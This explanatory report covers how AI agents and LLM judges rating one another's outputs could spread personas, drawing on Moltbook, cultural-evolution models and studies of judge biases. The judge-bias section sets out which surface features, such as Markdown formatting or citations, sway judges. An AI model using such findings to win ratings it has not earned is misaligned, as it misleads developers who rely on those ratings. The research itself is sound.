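# Which AI personas spread when AI agents rate one another's outputs

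## How one model's rating can shape another model's persona

Large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now routinely grade one another's writing. A model may score an answer during another model's training, pick the better of two drafts, or upvote a post on a website built for AI agents (programs that use an LLM to act on their own). These ratings influence which texts later models read and which answers developers train them to give. Over many rounds, they can change how models write, how they describe themselves and what values they profess. Researchers study this process using ideas from cultural evolution, a field that tries to explain why some habits, words and beliefs spread among people while others die out.

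Early activity on Moltbook, a Reddit-like forum where AI agents post, comment and vote, shows most of this process. The site opened on 28 January 2026, and that evening an agent called Dominus published its seventh post, asking whether Dominus's cycle of research and memory updates amounted to experiencing something or "just executing instructions". *Autoreflection* (Lewis, 2026) describes how two new agents responded. The next day, S1nth wrote that Dominus had "caused a 76-comment existential spiral". Carlotta, who had read Dominus asking "if we experience or simulate experiencing", asked the other agents what they saw in their own reflections. The voting step appears in ChatBotKit's *Moltbook Interaction and Reflection*, a log of one agent's session. The agent checked its feed, upvoted some posts, commented on one about uncertainty and performance, and then published its own reflection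 on authenticity.

The Dominus case is only suggestive. On a site with seven posts, any visitor would have come across the seventh regardless of its votes. People could also write posts and pass them off as an agent's, and Engadget's *What the hell is Moltbook, the social network for AI agents?* warned that nobody knew how much of the site was fake. Lewis found that Dominus posted two comments that night 0.43 seconds apart, and the second was 601 characters long, more than a person could type in that time. But Lewis concedes that the timing of the original post doesn't prove automation.

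### Personas, characters and raters

A persona here is a recognisable pattern of style, self-description and stated values in a model's output. For example, an agent has a persona if it writes in hedged, wistful paragraphs, calls itself a process without a past and says it values honesty, whether or not anything in the model corresponds to what it says. *The persona selection model*, by Claude's developer Anthropic, uses the term for the simulated people and robots that a model learns to produce from its training text. It compares them to Hamlet, whose psychology readers can discuss without believing he exists.

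A character is the persona that a developer or operator intends a model to keep across situations. Anthropic's *Claude’s Character* (2024) includes curiosity, open-mindedness and thoughtfulness among the traits the company was aiming for, and *Claude’s Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the company's intentions at much greater length. A model's outputs can differ from what its developer intended, and Anthropic acknowledged when it announced the constitution that Claude's outputs "might not always adhere" to it.

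A rater is any model that scores, ranks or upvotes another model's output. Some raters are LLM judges, which are ordinary language models prompted to score an answer or choose between answers. Anyone can change a judge's criteria by rewriting the prompt. Reward models take more work, because developers have to train them on preference data, meaning records of which answer a person or a model preferred. A trained reward model can give any text a numerical score, and developers use these scores to train other models. Agents that vote on a forum are also raters, with looser criteria than LLM judges or reward models. Moltbook's instructions, as Lewis summarises them, recommended that agents reward interesting content, which leaves most of the judgement to each agent's underlying model.

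### Four routes from a rating to later text

A rating has an effect only when something depends on it. It can move a post up a feed, make an agent more likely to save a passage in its notes, enter the data developers use for preference training, or help keep a text available until someone collects it to pretrain a future model.

A rating can shape another agent's persona fastest through ranking in a feed. An agent joins Moltbook by reading a file of instructions. Willison (2026), in *Moltbook is the most interesting place on the internet right now*, quotes the instruction to fetch a page from the site and follow it once four hours have passed since the last visit. The copy in ClawHub's *AyliFox Agent* sets the interval at thirty minutes. According to another copy, hosted by LM Studio, agents can sort posts by headings such as "hot" and "new", and after an upvote the site reports whether the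 agent already follows the author. This copy encourages agents to follow authors whose posts they have upvoted a few times, so a vote can also shape what the voter reads next.

By this route, an agent copies whatever is in its context window, the text a model can take into account at one time. This might be a topic, a turn of phrase or a stance towards its own existence. The effect can appear within minutes and may vanish when the session ends. It also depends on the agent having a narrow view of the population. For *Looking for Something Weird to Happen* (2026), researchers had owners put questions to their agents, and one agent could not tell whether its posts differed from other agents' because "I only see the feed".

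The effect lasts when an agent stores what it has picked up in its memory or prompt. Many Moltbook agents ran on OpenClaw, an open-source framework that keeps an agent's identity in editable text files. One file, SOUL.md, describes the agent's characteristics and loads at every activation. Another, MEMORY.md, holds a compressed history. If an agent writes a borrowed idea into either file, the idea can return in later sessions until somebody edits it out. Ratings contribute indirectly, by making an agent more likely to see a passage and perhaps more likely to keep it.

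Lewis reconstructs one such chain. AI-Noon, an assistant to a Muslim household in Singapore, introduced other agents to *ikhlas* (acting with sincerity), *riya* (acting for show) and *isnād* (the chain of narrators scholars use to authenticate a saying of the Prophet). Within hours, an agent called eudaemon_0 was using *riya* and *ikhlas* to discuss how it rebuilt itself from its files each session. A week later, a third agent, Kindred_Stardust, credited eudaemon_0 with the *isnād* idea and asked how to authenticate its own memories. Other agents took up *isnād* without much of AI-Noon's religious outlook, and mostly without naming AI-Noon. Of the 4,618 posts and comments by other agents that mention *isnād*, 1,431 name eudaemon_0 and 34 name AI-Noon.

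How eudaemon_0 retained the vocabulary is less certain. Lewis reasons that because the vocabulary persisted across sessions, it must have been stored in memory files or in the agent's own public posts. *Moltbook*, a tour of the site on the blog Astral Codex Ten, offers the guess that a private messaging app kept AI-Noon's words in eudaemon_0's prompt. Both explanations are inferences from what the agent posted.

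Preference training changes the model itself. In Anthropic's 2024 recipe for character training, Claude wrote user messages relevant to a desired trait, such as questions about values. It then wrote several answers to each message in keeping with a list of traits, and ranked them by how well they fitted. Anthropic trained a preference model (also called a reward model) on those rankings and used it to instil the traits. In January 2026 the company still listed "rankings of possible responses" among the data that Claude produces and that can help train later versions. Interconnects, a newsletter on AI, describes an open version that skips the scoring. A teacher model, GLM-4.5-Air, answers in character from a written description of a personality, and the training data marks its answers as better than those of a model that never saw the description.

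This route gives a model a disposition that needs no reminder in the context window and appears in conversations with people who have never heard of the rater. The change comes with the next round of training, usually weeks or months later. Training can also reinforce traits that nobody meant to reward. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how a reward for an optional "Nerdy" personality in ChatGPT also favoured metaphors about goblins and gremlins. Some of the playful answers that scored well contained these metaphors, so the model produced them more often. OpenAI then used such outputs as examples for further training, and the habit grew, including in answers outside the Nerdy setting. Staff first saw the pattern clearly in November 2025 and retired the personality in March 2026, but GPT-5.5 had begun training before they found the cause and still had the habit. OpenAI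 attributes the habit to a "reward signal" but leaves open whether a model computed it, so the episode shows how training can spread a trait but may not be a case of one model rating another.

An even slower route is through the text used to pretrain future models. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of documents. According to Anthropic, the model learns many personas this way, and later training refines one of them into the assistant that users meet. Anthropic worries that these personas include HAL 9000 and the Terminator, and would like developers to add better "AI role models". Posts in which agents describe what being an agent is like could also become a source of personas. Ratings matter here if developers filter text by score, or if popular posts are quoted and reposted until they appear in many places. Astral Codex Ten's *Best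 Of Moltbook* expects AI companies to think hard before training on the site, but notes that the material could spread from it in other ways.

From such text, a model would pick up a general expectation of how AIs talk more than any particular post, and it could do so only after a new training run. Lewis rules this route out for Moltbook's first days because no major developer released a model with new weights (the numbers that training sets) between the launch and 5 February. Whatever agents wrote about the site in that window therefore came from their context and files.

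### Variation, transmission and selection

Cultural evolution provides terms for comparing these routes. *Machine Culture* (Brinkmann, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) defines culture as information that can affect behaviour and that individuals acquire from one another. Culture evolves when a population contains different traits (variation), traits pass between individuals (transmission), and some traits spread more than others because individuals adopt them at different rates (selection). All three changed in Europe between 1300 and 1600. Chinese gunpowder added a new way of fighting, the printing press changed how information travelled, and a revived taste for Classical examples changed what people chose to imitate.

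The paper's term "machine culture" covers culture that machines mediate or generate. Recommender systems already select what people see, and chatbots transmit what people once learned from books or teachers. *Technohybridism* (2026) summarizes the idea as machines generating, transmitting and selecting cultural variants. Most of the examples that Brinkmann and colleagues discuss involve humans, but their table of what they call tentative conjectures includes one that doesn't require them, which is that if machines learn from machine-made content, selection among that content could become the main driver of cultural evolution.

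Agents that rate one another come close to that situation. They describe themselves in many ways, which supplies the variation, and reading, storing and training transmit it. It helps to define selection more narrowly than usual, as a change in a persona's share caused by ratings. This excludes gains a persona makes by luck or because the owners of a thousand agents happened to write similar prompts.

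Theories of how people choose what to copy go back to Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson's *Culture and the Evolutionary Process* (1985). Jansson (2026), in *The dynamics of cultural systems*, traces the field's "standard model", in which learners copy selectively, to this book. The baseline is neutral copying, where a learner adopts a trait with a probability equal to its share among the people the learner observes. Jansson's example of a cultural trait, ripped jeans, can illustrate three departures from this baseline.

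Someone who buys ripped jeans because they like the look has a content bias, meaning that the trait itself attracts them. If they buy the jeans because an admired singer wears them, they have a prestige bias, which depends on the standing of whoever shows the trait. A conformist bias means adopting the majority's trait more often than random copying would produce. In a class where six pupils in ten wear ripped jeans, a newcomer who copied one classmate at random would end up in them six times in ten, while a conformist newcomer would do so more often, perhaps nine times in ten. Going along with the majority is therefore not enough to show conformist bias, since random copiers would also do so most of the time.

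Content bias, conformist bias and prestige bias all have counterparts among raters. An LLM judge that compares two unsigned answers without seeing vote counts can judge only their content. Conformist bias becomes possible if the judge sees the votes, as does prestige bias if it sees the author's name. A feed sorted by votes makes these biases harder to identify, because it changes which posts are visible. If a reflective persona accounts for six posts in ten on a site but nine in ten on the front page, an agent that copies neutrally from the front page will look like a conformist to anyone who counts posts across the whole site.

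Jansson adds that traits come in packages, and their meaning depends on the package. Ripped jeans mean one thing beside punk records and another in a fashion chain. A persona is also a package, so a rater that rewards one part of it, such as a candid tone, may help spread the claims about consciousness that come with it. OpenAI's goblins spread this way, alongside playfulness.

Cultural attraction theory offers a rival explanation for any persona that becomes common. The theory, which Jansson traces to the anthropologist Dan Sperber, holds that people reconstruct what they hear, and that their reconstructions drift towards the same few forms even when nobody prefers those forms in choosing whom to copy. Agents built on the same model could converge this way without any votes. Lewis suspects that Moltbook's contemplative voice arose similarly and attributes much of it to OpenClaw's default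 files, one of which includes the line "You're becoming someone." To credit ratings with the spread of a persona, a study needs to compare cases where the ratings differ but the models and prompts are the same.

### Rated highly, copied and persistent

The persona that raters score highest can differ from the one other models take up, and both can differ from the one that is still there after a week or after the next training run. An example of each difference appeared on Moltbook in its first days.

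An agent named Shellraiser declared itself king and received 316,416 upvotes, more than the site had agents. Astral Codex Ten concluded that Shellraiser's owner had found a way to manufacture votes. A total like that is not evidence that any agent liked the persona or imitated it. Agents also don't always imitate the personas they see. Fred_OC, a newly created agent quoted by The Independent, said it had seen many posts about consciousness and existential crises, but that it was there "to make money, not philosophy".

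How long a persona lasts depends heavily on how the agent acquired it. Agents founded religions rapidly in Moltbook's opening days, but Astral Codex Ten judged them "much better at founding things than continuing them". The blogger attributed this to the limited length of task that the underlying model, Claude Opus 4.5, could manage. It had even odds of finishing work that would take a person about four hours. eudaemon_0, by contrast, brought up *ikhlas* everywhere, which led the blogger to wish for something between instant forgetting and a permanent place in the prompt. A persona may also persist without any help from raters. Captain Clawd, another agent on the site, talked like a pirate, presumably because its owner had told it to, and would have continued however the others voted.

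## A model of how a persona's share changes

A small mathematical model can show how each copying bias, acting alone, would change a persona's share. The simplest version has two personas, A and B, and agents that only copy. In each round, every agent reads some texts and adopts the persona of one of them. Ratings affect only which texts agents copy.

### Selection by ratings

Let p be A's share of the texts in circulation, so that B's share is 1 − p. Each persona also has a rating weight, wA or wB, which is the average number of copies that one of its texts produces, given the ratings it gets. The average weight across the population is w̄ = p × wA + (1 − p) × wB, and A's share in the next round is

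p′ = p × wA / w̄

*Natural selection. IV. The Price equation* (Frank, 2012) uses the same rule to define fitness in biology. Because the rule divides by w̄, only relative weights affect the shares. If raters became twice as generous to both personas, neither share would change.

Suppose A starts at 1% and has a weight of 1.2, against 1 for B. The average weight is then 1.002, and A's share rises to just under 1.2%. Later rounds are easier to follow in odds, p/(1 − p), because every round multiplies A's odds by the same number, r = wA/wB. A starts at odds of 1 to 99, so its share passes 50% once its odds have grown by a factor of more than 99. That takes 26 rounds with r = 1.2 and 95 rounds with r = 1.05.

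A's share follows an S-shaped curve. With the 1.2-fold advantage, A has about 6% of the texts after ten rounds, 28% after twenty and 94% after forty. The gain in one round is p(1 − p)(wA − wB)/w̄, which is small when either persona is rare. The continuous-time version for any number of personas is the replicator equation, dpᵢ/dt = pᵢ(fᵢ − f̄), where pᵢ is the share of persona i, fᵢ is its growth rate, or fitness, and f̄ is the average fitness. Personas with above-average fitness gain share, and those with below-average fitness lose it.

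The length of a round depends on the route by which personas spread. If every agent on Moltbook visited every four hours and reconsidered its persona each time, 26 rounds would take a little over four days. If each round meant training a new model every three months, 26 rounds would take six and a half years.

### Changes during copying

Agents rarely copy faithfully. On Moltbook, *isnād* spread without most of AI-Noon's religious outlook. The Price equation, named after George Price, separates this kind of change from selection:

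w̄ × Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E(w × Δz)

In this equation, z is any measurable feature of a text, such as how many religious terms it contains, and Δz̄ is the change in the population's average z over one round. The covariance, Cov(w, z), is the part due to selection, and it is positive when texts with more of the feature produce more copies. Δz is the difference in z between a text and its copies. E(w × Δz) averages this difference over the population, giving more weight to texts with more copies, and so measures change during copying.

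The two parts can cancel. Let z be 1 for a text in persona A and 0 for one in persona B. Suppose A has 40% of the texts and a 1.2-fold advantage. Selection alone would add 4.4 percentage points. If one in ten copies of an A text comes out as B, copying removes the same 4.4 points, and A stays at 40% indefinitely even though raters still favour it. *Natural selection. III. Selection versus transmission and the levels of selection* (2011) describes such cases as a balance between selective improvement and decay in transmission. A persona whose share has stopped growing may therefore still be under selection.

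The equation is true of any process, and some biologists criticize it for this. Frank quotes critics who compare it to the footballer Johan Cruyff's advice to score one more goal than the opponent. Frank accepts that the equation is a tautology but values it for separating selection from everything else. We cannot use the equation alone to forecast many rounds, because the weights and the copying errors may change between rounds. The rest of the model consists of assumptions about how they change.

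### Reward training as selection

Developers who train a model on ratings usually want higher scores without losing the abilities it already has. They therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model, measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, give the solution to this problem:

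new probability = old probability × exp(β × R) / Z

R is the reward for a given answer to a given prompt, β sets how strongly training follows the reward, and Z makes the probabilities add up to one. The formula is the same as the selection rule, with exp(β × R) as the rating weight and Z as the average weight, but p now means the probability that one model answers a prompt in persona A.

A single training run can change a persona's share as much as many rounds in a feed. If answers in persona A earn more reward than answers in persona B, training multiplies A's odds by exp(β × reward gap). A product of 0.18 gives the 1.2-fold advantage of the earlier example, while 4.6 multiplies the odds by 99, which takes a persona from 1% to 50%. Papers define β differently. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) uses it for the strength of the penalty, so the weight becomes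 exp(R/β) and a larger β means less change.

The resemblance to evolution reflects shared mathematics. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) derives the same formula by treating the starting model as a prior and the reward as evidence. *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning* (Frank, 2025) derives Bayesian updating, natural selection and several common training algorithms from the Price equation.

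Still, the exponential formula describes an ideal end point that practical algorithms only approximate. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out the path taken by one of them, group relative policy optimization (GRPO). In GRPO, a model writes several answers to the same prompt, a grader scores them, and training makes the answers that beat the group's average more likely. Rad and colleagues studied correct and incorrect answers with a grader that makes mistakes. Carried over to personas, their equation for a pass-or-fail grader is

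dp/dt = η × (J/σ) × p²(1 − p)²

J is the grader's pass rate for A minus its pass rate for B, σ is the standard deviation of the grades, and η is the learning rate. When J is zero, the grades carry no information about persona, and A's share has no tendency to rise or fall. Rad and colleagues saw the predicted switch at J = 0 when they trained a small model to write Python code with deliberately corrupted grades.

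This equation has p²(1 − p)² where the ordinary replicator equation has p(1 − p). The extra factor is about 0.01 for a persona at 1% and 0.25 at an even split, so it slows the spread of rare personas. It also changes what happens when personas are scored equally. Under the simple selection rule, two personas with equal weights keep the same odds relative to each other. In the GRPO model, among answer types that the grader scores equally, the one with the highest starting probability eventually ends up with all the probability. A persona could therefore become dominant in this sort of training because it was already the model's most likely response, even though no grader preferred it to the runner-up.

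None of these rules can create a new persona, because any weight multiplied by a share of zero is zero. Something else has to introduce the persona, such as a prompt, an unusual sample or a human owner.

### Raters that prefer their own model

So far all raters have had the same taste. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, analysed experiments in which several models each chose between model-written and human-written texts. Żatuchin's statistical model allows raters to differ, and in simplified form it reads

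rating = text's general appeal + rater's leniency + γ, if the rater and the text share a model

General appeal is what raters of every kind like about the text. Leniency is how readily a particular rater favours model-written text, whichever model wrote it. The own-model premium, γ, is the bonus a rater adds for text from its own model.

Now suppose that one model writes in persona A and another in persona B, that every agent rates as well as writes, and that all raters see both kinds of text. A share p of the raters are then of A's kind. Averaged over all raters, the two scores are

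A's score = A's appeal + average leniency + γp

B's score = B's appeal + average leniency + γ(1 − p)

Subtracting one from the other removes the leniency, because lenient raters are lenient to both. If a is the gap in general appeal, A's appeal minus B's, then A scores higher and grows when

a + γ(2p − 1) > 0

For a positive premium, A gains share only when p exceeds ½ − a/(2γ). With γ = 0.148 and an invented advantage for A of a = 0.05, this threshold is about 33%. Above it, A's growth adds raters of its own kind, which raises its score further. If A starts below the threshold, it dies out even though raters without the premium would prefer it. With γ = 0.019 and the same a, the threshold is negative, so A grows from any share, as does any persona whose appeal advantage is larger than the premium.

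These numbers are only illustrations. Żatuchin estimated the two values of γ in different experiments, and they measure how far a rater's choice rate shifts when the text is its own. Nobody knows how many extra copies a five-point rise in that rate would produce, so the values are not fitnesses. The number of rounds depends on how that rate converts into copies, but the threshold doesn't, provided that a and γ are on the same scale and higher scores always mean more copies.

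Two changes to the set-up matter more than the exact value of γ. If a developer has a single judge grade every text, p stays fixed at 1 or 0 however common A becomes. A judge built on B's model would score A at a − γ relative to B, or −0.098 with the larger premium, and A's share would fall whatever its starting value. The premium also depends on which model wrote the text, so it helps a persona only if mostly one model's agents use that persona. If half of each model's agents wrote in persona A, the premium would benefit both personas equally and γ would drop out of the formula.

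### Conformity and prestige

The own-model premium favours whichever kind of rater is more numerous, so its effect can look like conformity even when the raters have no idea which persona is popular. Actual conformist bias works through what an agent can see. Kunst and Mesoudi (2024), in *Decoding the Dynamics of Cultural Change*, a paper on how migrants and their hosts adopt one another's habits, write the probability of taking up A as

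P(A) = p^f / (p^f + (1 − p)^f)

The exponent f measures the strength of conformity. When f = 1, the formula reduces to p, which is neutral copying. When f = 2, an agent that sees A in 60% of texts adopts it 69% of the time. The newcomer who wore ripped jeans nine times in ten would have an f of about 5.4.

Kunst and Mesoudi show that even weak conformity (f = 1.1) takes the initial majority to 100%. By their formula, a 60% majority passes 99% after 26 rounds, the same time a persona with a 1.2-fold advantage takes to grow from 1% to 50%.

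Conformity can also stop a persona that raters like from spreading. Suppose a rating advantage r multiplies the conformist odds of adoption, so that new odds = r × (old odds)^f. With r = 1.2 and f = 1.1, A grows only if its share of the texts is above about 14%. The persona that started at 1% and took over in the earlier example therefore disappears. With r = 1.05 and the same f, the threshold is about 38%.

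With many personas, an agent can favour a common one even if its share is well under half. *Inferring individual-level processes from population-level patterns in cultural evolution* uses a formula in which conformity helps any variant whose share exceeds 1/n, where n is the number of variants present. With ten personas, one with a 15% share would benefit.

LLM agents do show a combination of conformity and preference. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, ran groups of agents, all built on the same model, that had to support one of two opinions. At each step, the researchers told one randomly chosen agent what all the others supported and asked for its own choice. Across nine models and 100 pairs of opinions, the answers mostly fitted the curve

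P(A) = ½ × [1 + tanh(k(m + h))]

Here m is the share supporting A minus the share supporting B, or 2p − 1. The function tanh rises in an S-shape from −1 to 1. The number k is the pull of the majority, and h is the model's own bias towards A. (The paper calls the pull β, a letter already in use here for reward strength.)

Without a bias, a group reaches a lasting majority only if k is above 1, as *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (2024) also reports. With a bias, a strong enough pull can keep a group on the side its members would not choose if they started evenly split. For k = 2, this is possible if h is below about 0.27.

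Groups of 50 agents built on the model Gemma 3 27B behaved in this way on one pair of opinions about gender and biological sex. Groups that started evenly split always ended up supporting gender self-identification. When only 10% of the agents supported it at the start, almost every group moved to the opposite view. When the choice was between renewable energy and fossil fuels, groups built on the same model ended up supporting renewables from every starting split. In the theory, this happens because the bias is larger relative to the pull of the majority. De Marzo and colleagues then added 35 agents that never changed their minds to a group of 50 on the gender question. The group switched sides and did not switch back after the researchers removed the added agents. In these experiments, agents had to choose between two opinions and could see the whole group's views, whereas an agent on a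 forum sees only its feed.

Prestige bias weights a persona's share of texts by its authors' standing. Suppose that ten authors in a hundred have a standing of 10, the rest have a standing of 1, and agents copy authors in proportion to standing. The ten then provide 100 of every 190 copies, about 53%. If they are the only authors who write in persona A, its share rises from 10% to 53% in one round. If they wrote in persona B instead, and some of the other authors wrote in A, A's share would fall.

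How agents get their standing can affect whether a trait becomes prevalent. In *Formalising prestige bias*, Nakata, Masumi and Toya (2024) simulated 100 agents, each with one of two traits. In one version, a tenth of the agents had a fixed high standing. In the other, an agent's standing was the number of times others had already copied it, which is closer to a follower count. When agents switched traits at random 1% of the time, neither trait became prevalent with fixed standing, but with earned standing one trait became prevalent and then the other replaced it, sometimes in a single step. Nakata and colleagues attribute most of this to inequality. Earned standing became concentrated in very few agents, and when one of them switched traits, much of the population followed.

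### Default habits

An agent can also write in persona A because its model tends to, whatever the agent has read. De Marzo, Alboré and Garcia (2026), in *Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild*, needed such a term to describe how AI agents chose between rival wordings on a public wiki:

P(A) = μA + (1 − μA − μB)ρ

A's share of the examples an agent can see is ρ. An agent that sees only B still writes A with probability μA, and one that sees only A still writes B with probability μB. De Marzo and colleagues interpret these two minimum probabilities as the agent's own habit. As ρ goes from 0 to 1, the probability that the agent writes A rises linearly from μA to 1 − μB.

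Suppose that agents see a fair sample of the population, so that ρ equals A's current share. The share stops changing when ρ = μA + (1 − μA − μB)ρ. Moving the terms in ρ to one side gives ρ(μA + μB) = μA, and the long-run share is

ρ* = μA / (μA + μB)

A's final share doesn't depend on its starting share. If μA is 0.06 and μB is 0.02, A settles at 75% whether it began at 1% or 99%. Each round closes 8% of the remaining distance to 75%, so an A that begins at 1% passes 50% in 14 rounds, compared with 26 rounds when it had a 1.2-fold rating advantage and there were no habits. Here no rater prefers A, and no agent copies it more often than its share would predict. In the Price equation, the whole rise comes from change during copying, because B texts turn into A more often than A texts turn into B.

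Habits this weak would be hard to notice in a single agent. On the wiki, the two floors added up to an average of 0.09 to 0.28, depending on the kind of wording, so sums like the 0.08 in this example are realistic for small choices of style. Nobody has fitted the formula to whole personas. A habit of self-description could be much stronger, particularly when an agent loads the description from a file at every session.

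Ratings can still change A's long-run share. If the habits are reversed, so that μA is 0.02 and μB is 0.06, A settles at 25% without ratings. If higher ratings make each A text 1.2 times as visible as a B text, A's long-run share rises to 69%. With a 1.05-fold advantage, it rises only to 38%, so A remains in the minority even though raters consistently prefer it. A does not take over completely in either case, because some agents always fall back on B.

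### What each mechanism predicts

Any of these mechanisms could make A's share rise. To tell them apart, a study has to look at how the rise depends on A's current share and which interventions stop it.

| Mechanism | What happens to A's odds | What would alter the result |
|---|---|---|
| Shared preference among raters | Grow by about the same factor in every round, at any share | Shuffling the ratings |
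| Reward training with a KL penalty | Change by a factor of exp(β × reward gap) in one run | A different β or reward model |
| Own-model premium | Rise or fall with the mix of raters, even for identical texts | Replacing the raters' models |
| Conformist bias | Fall below a threshold share and rise above it | Hiding how common A is, or starting A at another share |
| Prestige bias | Follow the persona of prominent authors, sometimes with sudden reversals | Exchanging the authors' names |
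| Default habits | Grow fastest when A is rare, then settle at the same level from any start | A different model or default prompt |
| Neutral copying | Wander at random, with no average change in A's share | Changing how many texts agents copy from |

*Measuring frequency-dependent selection in culture* (Newberry and Plotkin, 2021) applied this kind of test to first names, plotting how fast a name grows against how common it is. Neutral copying would give a flat line at zero. In the United States, names given to about one baby in 10,000 grew by 1.4% a year, while those given to more than one in 100 shrank by 1.6%, the opposite of what conformity would produce. Biblical names grew faster than other names at every level of popularity, as expected under a content bias.

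Such a plot cannot always identify the cause. Purebred dogs in the United States show the same advantage for rare breeds, and Newberry and Plotkin reproduced it in a simulation where owners preferred newer breeds. Default habits would produce a similar pattern, since they increase a persona's share most when it is rare. To tell these causes apart, one could ask agents that have never seen A to write something. If they produce A anyway, its early growth can be explained without a preference for novelty.

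A study first has to rule out chance. When agents copy at random, a persona's share drifts, typically by the square root of p(1 − p)/N in a round, where p is the persona's current share and N is the number of texts in the sample that agents copy. When N is 100, a persona at 1% drifts by about one percentage point a round, while a 1.2-fold advantage adds only a fifth of a point. The early spread of even a well-liked persona is therefore mostly luck. Under neutral copying without innovation, a persona that starts at 1% eventually takes over the whole population in one run out of a hundred, and anyone who studies only that run will think the persona had a steady advantage.

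Drift can be strong even on a large site. If all agents copy from the same thirty posts on a front page, drift is as strong as in a population of thirty, and a persona with a 50% share typically gains or loses nine percentage points a round, regardless of how many agents read the page.

An S-shaped rise does not prove selection either. In *Evolutionary forces in language change*, Ahern, Newberry and colleagues (2016) show that random drift can produce one when researchers group the data into periods. They used a test that rejects drift only if the changes are too consistent for a neutral population of any size. The test rejected drift for six of 36 English verbs with competing past tenses, including the change from "sneaked" to "snuck". It did not reject drift for the change from "spilt" to "spilled", which linguists had described as a trend towards regular forms.

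Failing to reject drift doesn't show that ratings had no effect. *Stochasticity in cultural evolution* notes, of earlier work on names and dog breeds, that several processes can produce the same distribution of popularity as neutral copying. More recently, a neutral model in which the wiki agents copied pieces of usernames at random, and invented a new piece 7% of the time, came close to the observed popularity of those pieces. For personas, the most direct baseline is a set of repeated runs with the votes shuffled among the posts and everything else unchanged. Ratings have selected a persona if its share rises more with the real votes than the spread of the shuffled runs can explain.

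## Which styles LLM judges reward, and whether they favour their own model

When agents rate one another's outputs, a persona spreads only if its texts are rated higher than its rivals' texts. A text's rating depends partly on its quality, but it can also depend on how the text looks and sounds, or on which model wrote it. If raters built on different models all prefer the same kind of prose, that prose can spread through a mixed population even if few agents write that way at first. If each rater favours its own model's prose, the most common model has the advantage.

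### Position, length and formatting

Recent LLM judges behave differently from early ones. In 2023, Zheng and colleagues reported that LLM judges favoured some answers for their position, some for their length and some because the judge itself had written them. Guides still repeat this list. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026), for instance, puts the bias towards longer answers at 10–20%.

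The order in which answers are shown influences recent LLM judges much less than it influenced older ones. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) showed judges the same pairs of answers in both orders and compared how many verdicts changed with how many changed when the same prompt was sent twice. Swapping the answers changed 37 and 21 more verdicts per 100 for two judges from 2024, but at most 6 more for any of five judges from 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5.

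Typed decision models are a newer kind of judge. They return a probability for each permitted answer without writing any text, and they cost about 1/37 as much as a 2026 LLM judge. Lukassen and colleagues tested eight of them, and all had the position bias seen in older judges, with up to 24 extra changes per 100 decisions.

LLM judges tend to favour longer answers, but this seems to be because longer answers often contain more, not because judges reward padding. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, doubling an answer's length was associated with a gain of 1.3 to 3 places in a judge's ranking, even after adjustment for the model that wrote it. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) reports strong correlations between length and score among answers to the same question, from 0.60 to 0.74 across six judges. Yet one model's answers averaged about 230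 characters and another's about 520, and their mean scores were almost the same (0.875 and 0.868), because the judges were rewarding the points an answer covered. Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, likewise found that the link between length and the scores of nine older judges almost disappeared after they controlled for human scores.

In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) tested padding alone by having a model stretch answers to almost three times their length without adding facts. The bias score is the share of pairs in which a judge preferred the longer version minus the share in which it preferred the shorter. It was +0.44 for Llama 3.3 70B, +0.40 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and +0.24 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but −0.04 for GPT-4o and −0.12 for Claude Sonnet 4. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) reports a length bias below 0.011 in all 21 judges examined. Lukassen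 and colleagues found that the five 2026 judges they tested marked padding down, sometimes so much that they rejected the better answer. An agent that only makes its answers longer should therefore not expect better ratings from current judges.

Formatting had a much larger effect. Soumik also gave judges pairs with identical content, one in plain prose and one in Markdown, the code that produces headings, bullet points and bold type. On the same scale, the preference for Markdown was +0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, +0.72 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, +0.68 for Claude Sonnet 4 and +0.40 for Llama 3.3, but only +0.10 for GPT-4o. If there were no ties, a score of +0.76 means the judge chose Markdown in 88% of pairs.

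On a sample of 30 pairs, two human annotators chose Markdown 57% of the time, while the four LLM judges (out of five) with a clear preference chose it 73–97% of the time. Two annotators are too few to show what people in general prefer, and all five judges predate 2026. Judges like these would favour a persona that answers in lists with headings over one that gives the same answers in paragraphs.

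### Tone, citations and claimed majorities

The effect of a confident tone is harder to assess. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* warns that judges reward an authoritative tone even when the content is wrong, but gives the size of the effect only as "variable". *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (2026) describes a test built from 500 items in TruthfulQA, a set of questions that tempt people into false answers. For each item, a model makes the wrong answer more convincing and the right one less convincing. The test can show whether this misleads a judge, but not how much a confident tone alone affects the judgment, because both answers change.

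In tests, an emotional tone made judges less likely to prefer an answer. Lukassen and colleagues used answers to maths and science questions that GPT-4-Turbo had rewritten in a cheerful, sad, angry or fearful tone. When the better answer was the emotional one, the accuracy of a typical typed decision model fell from 99% to 42%. The 2026 LLM judges were also biased, at least as strongly as the 2024 judges. The rewriting may also have made the answers less clear, so tone may not explain the whole drop. We also can't infer much from maths answers about a forum, where an agent might upvote a melancholy reflection because it is melancholy. But an emotional persona is at a disadvantage if a developer uses such a judge to grade factual answers.

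Citations can raise or lower an answer's chance of being preferred. The accuracy of the median typed decision model fell from 66% to 41% when Lukassen and colleagues added an invented citation to the better answer, and rose to 81% when they added it to the worse one. The 2026 LLM judges were also less likely to choose the better answer when it had such a citation. Some of the invented citations were implausible, so the judges may have had good reason. In answers to research questions, where citations belong, *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) found that four LLM judges preferred answers with more diverse sources. The effect on win rates was 5 to 8 percentage points, larger than the effect among people.

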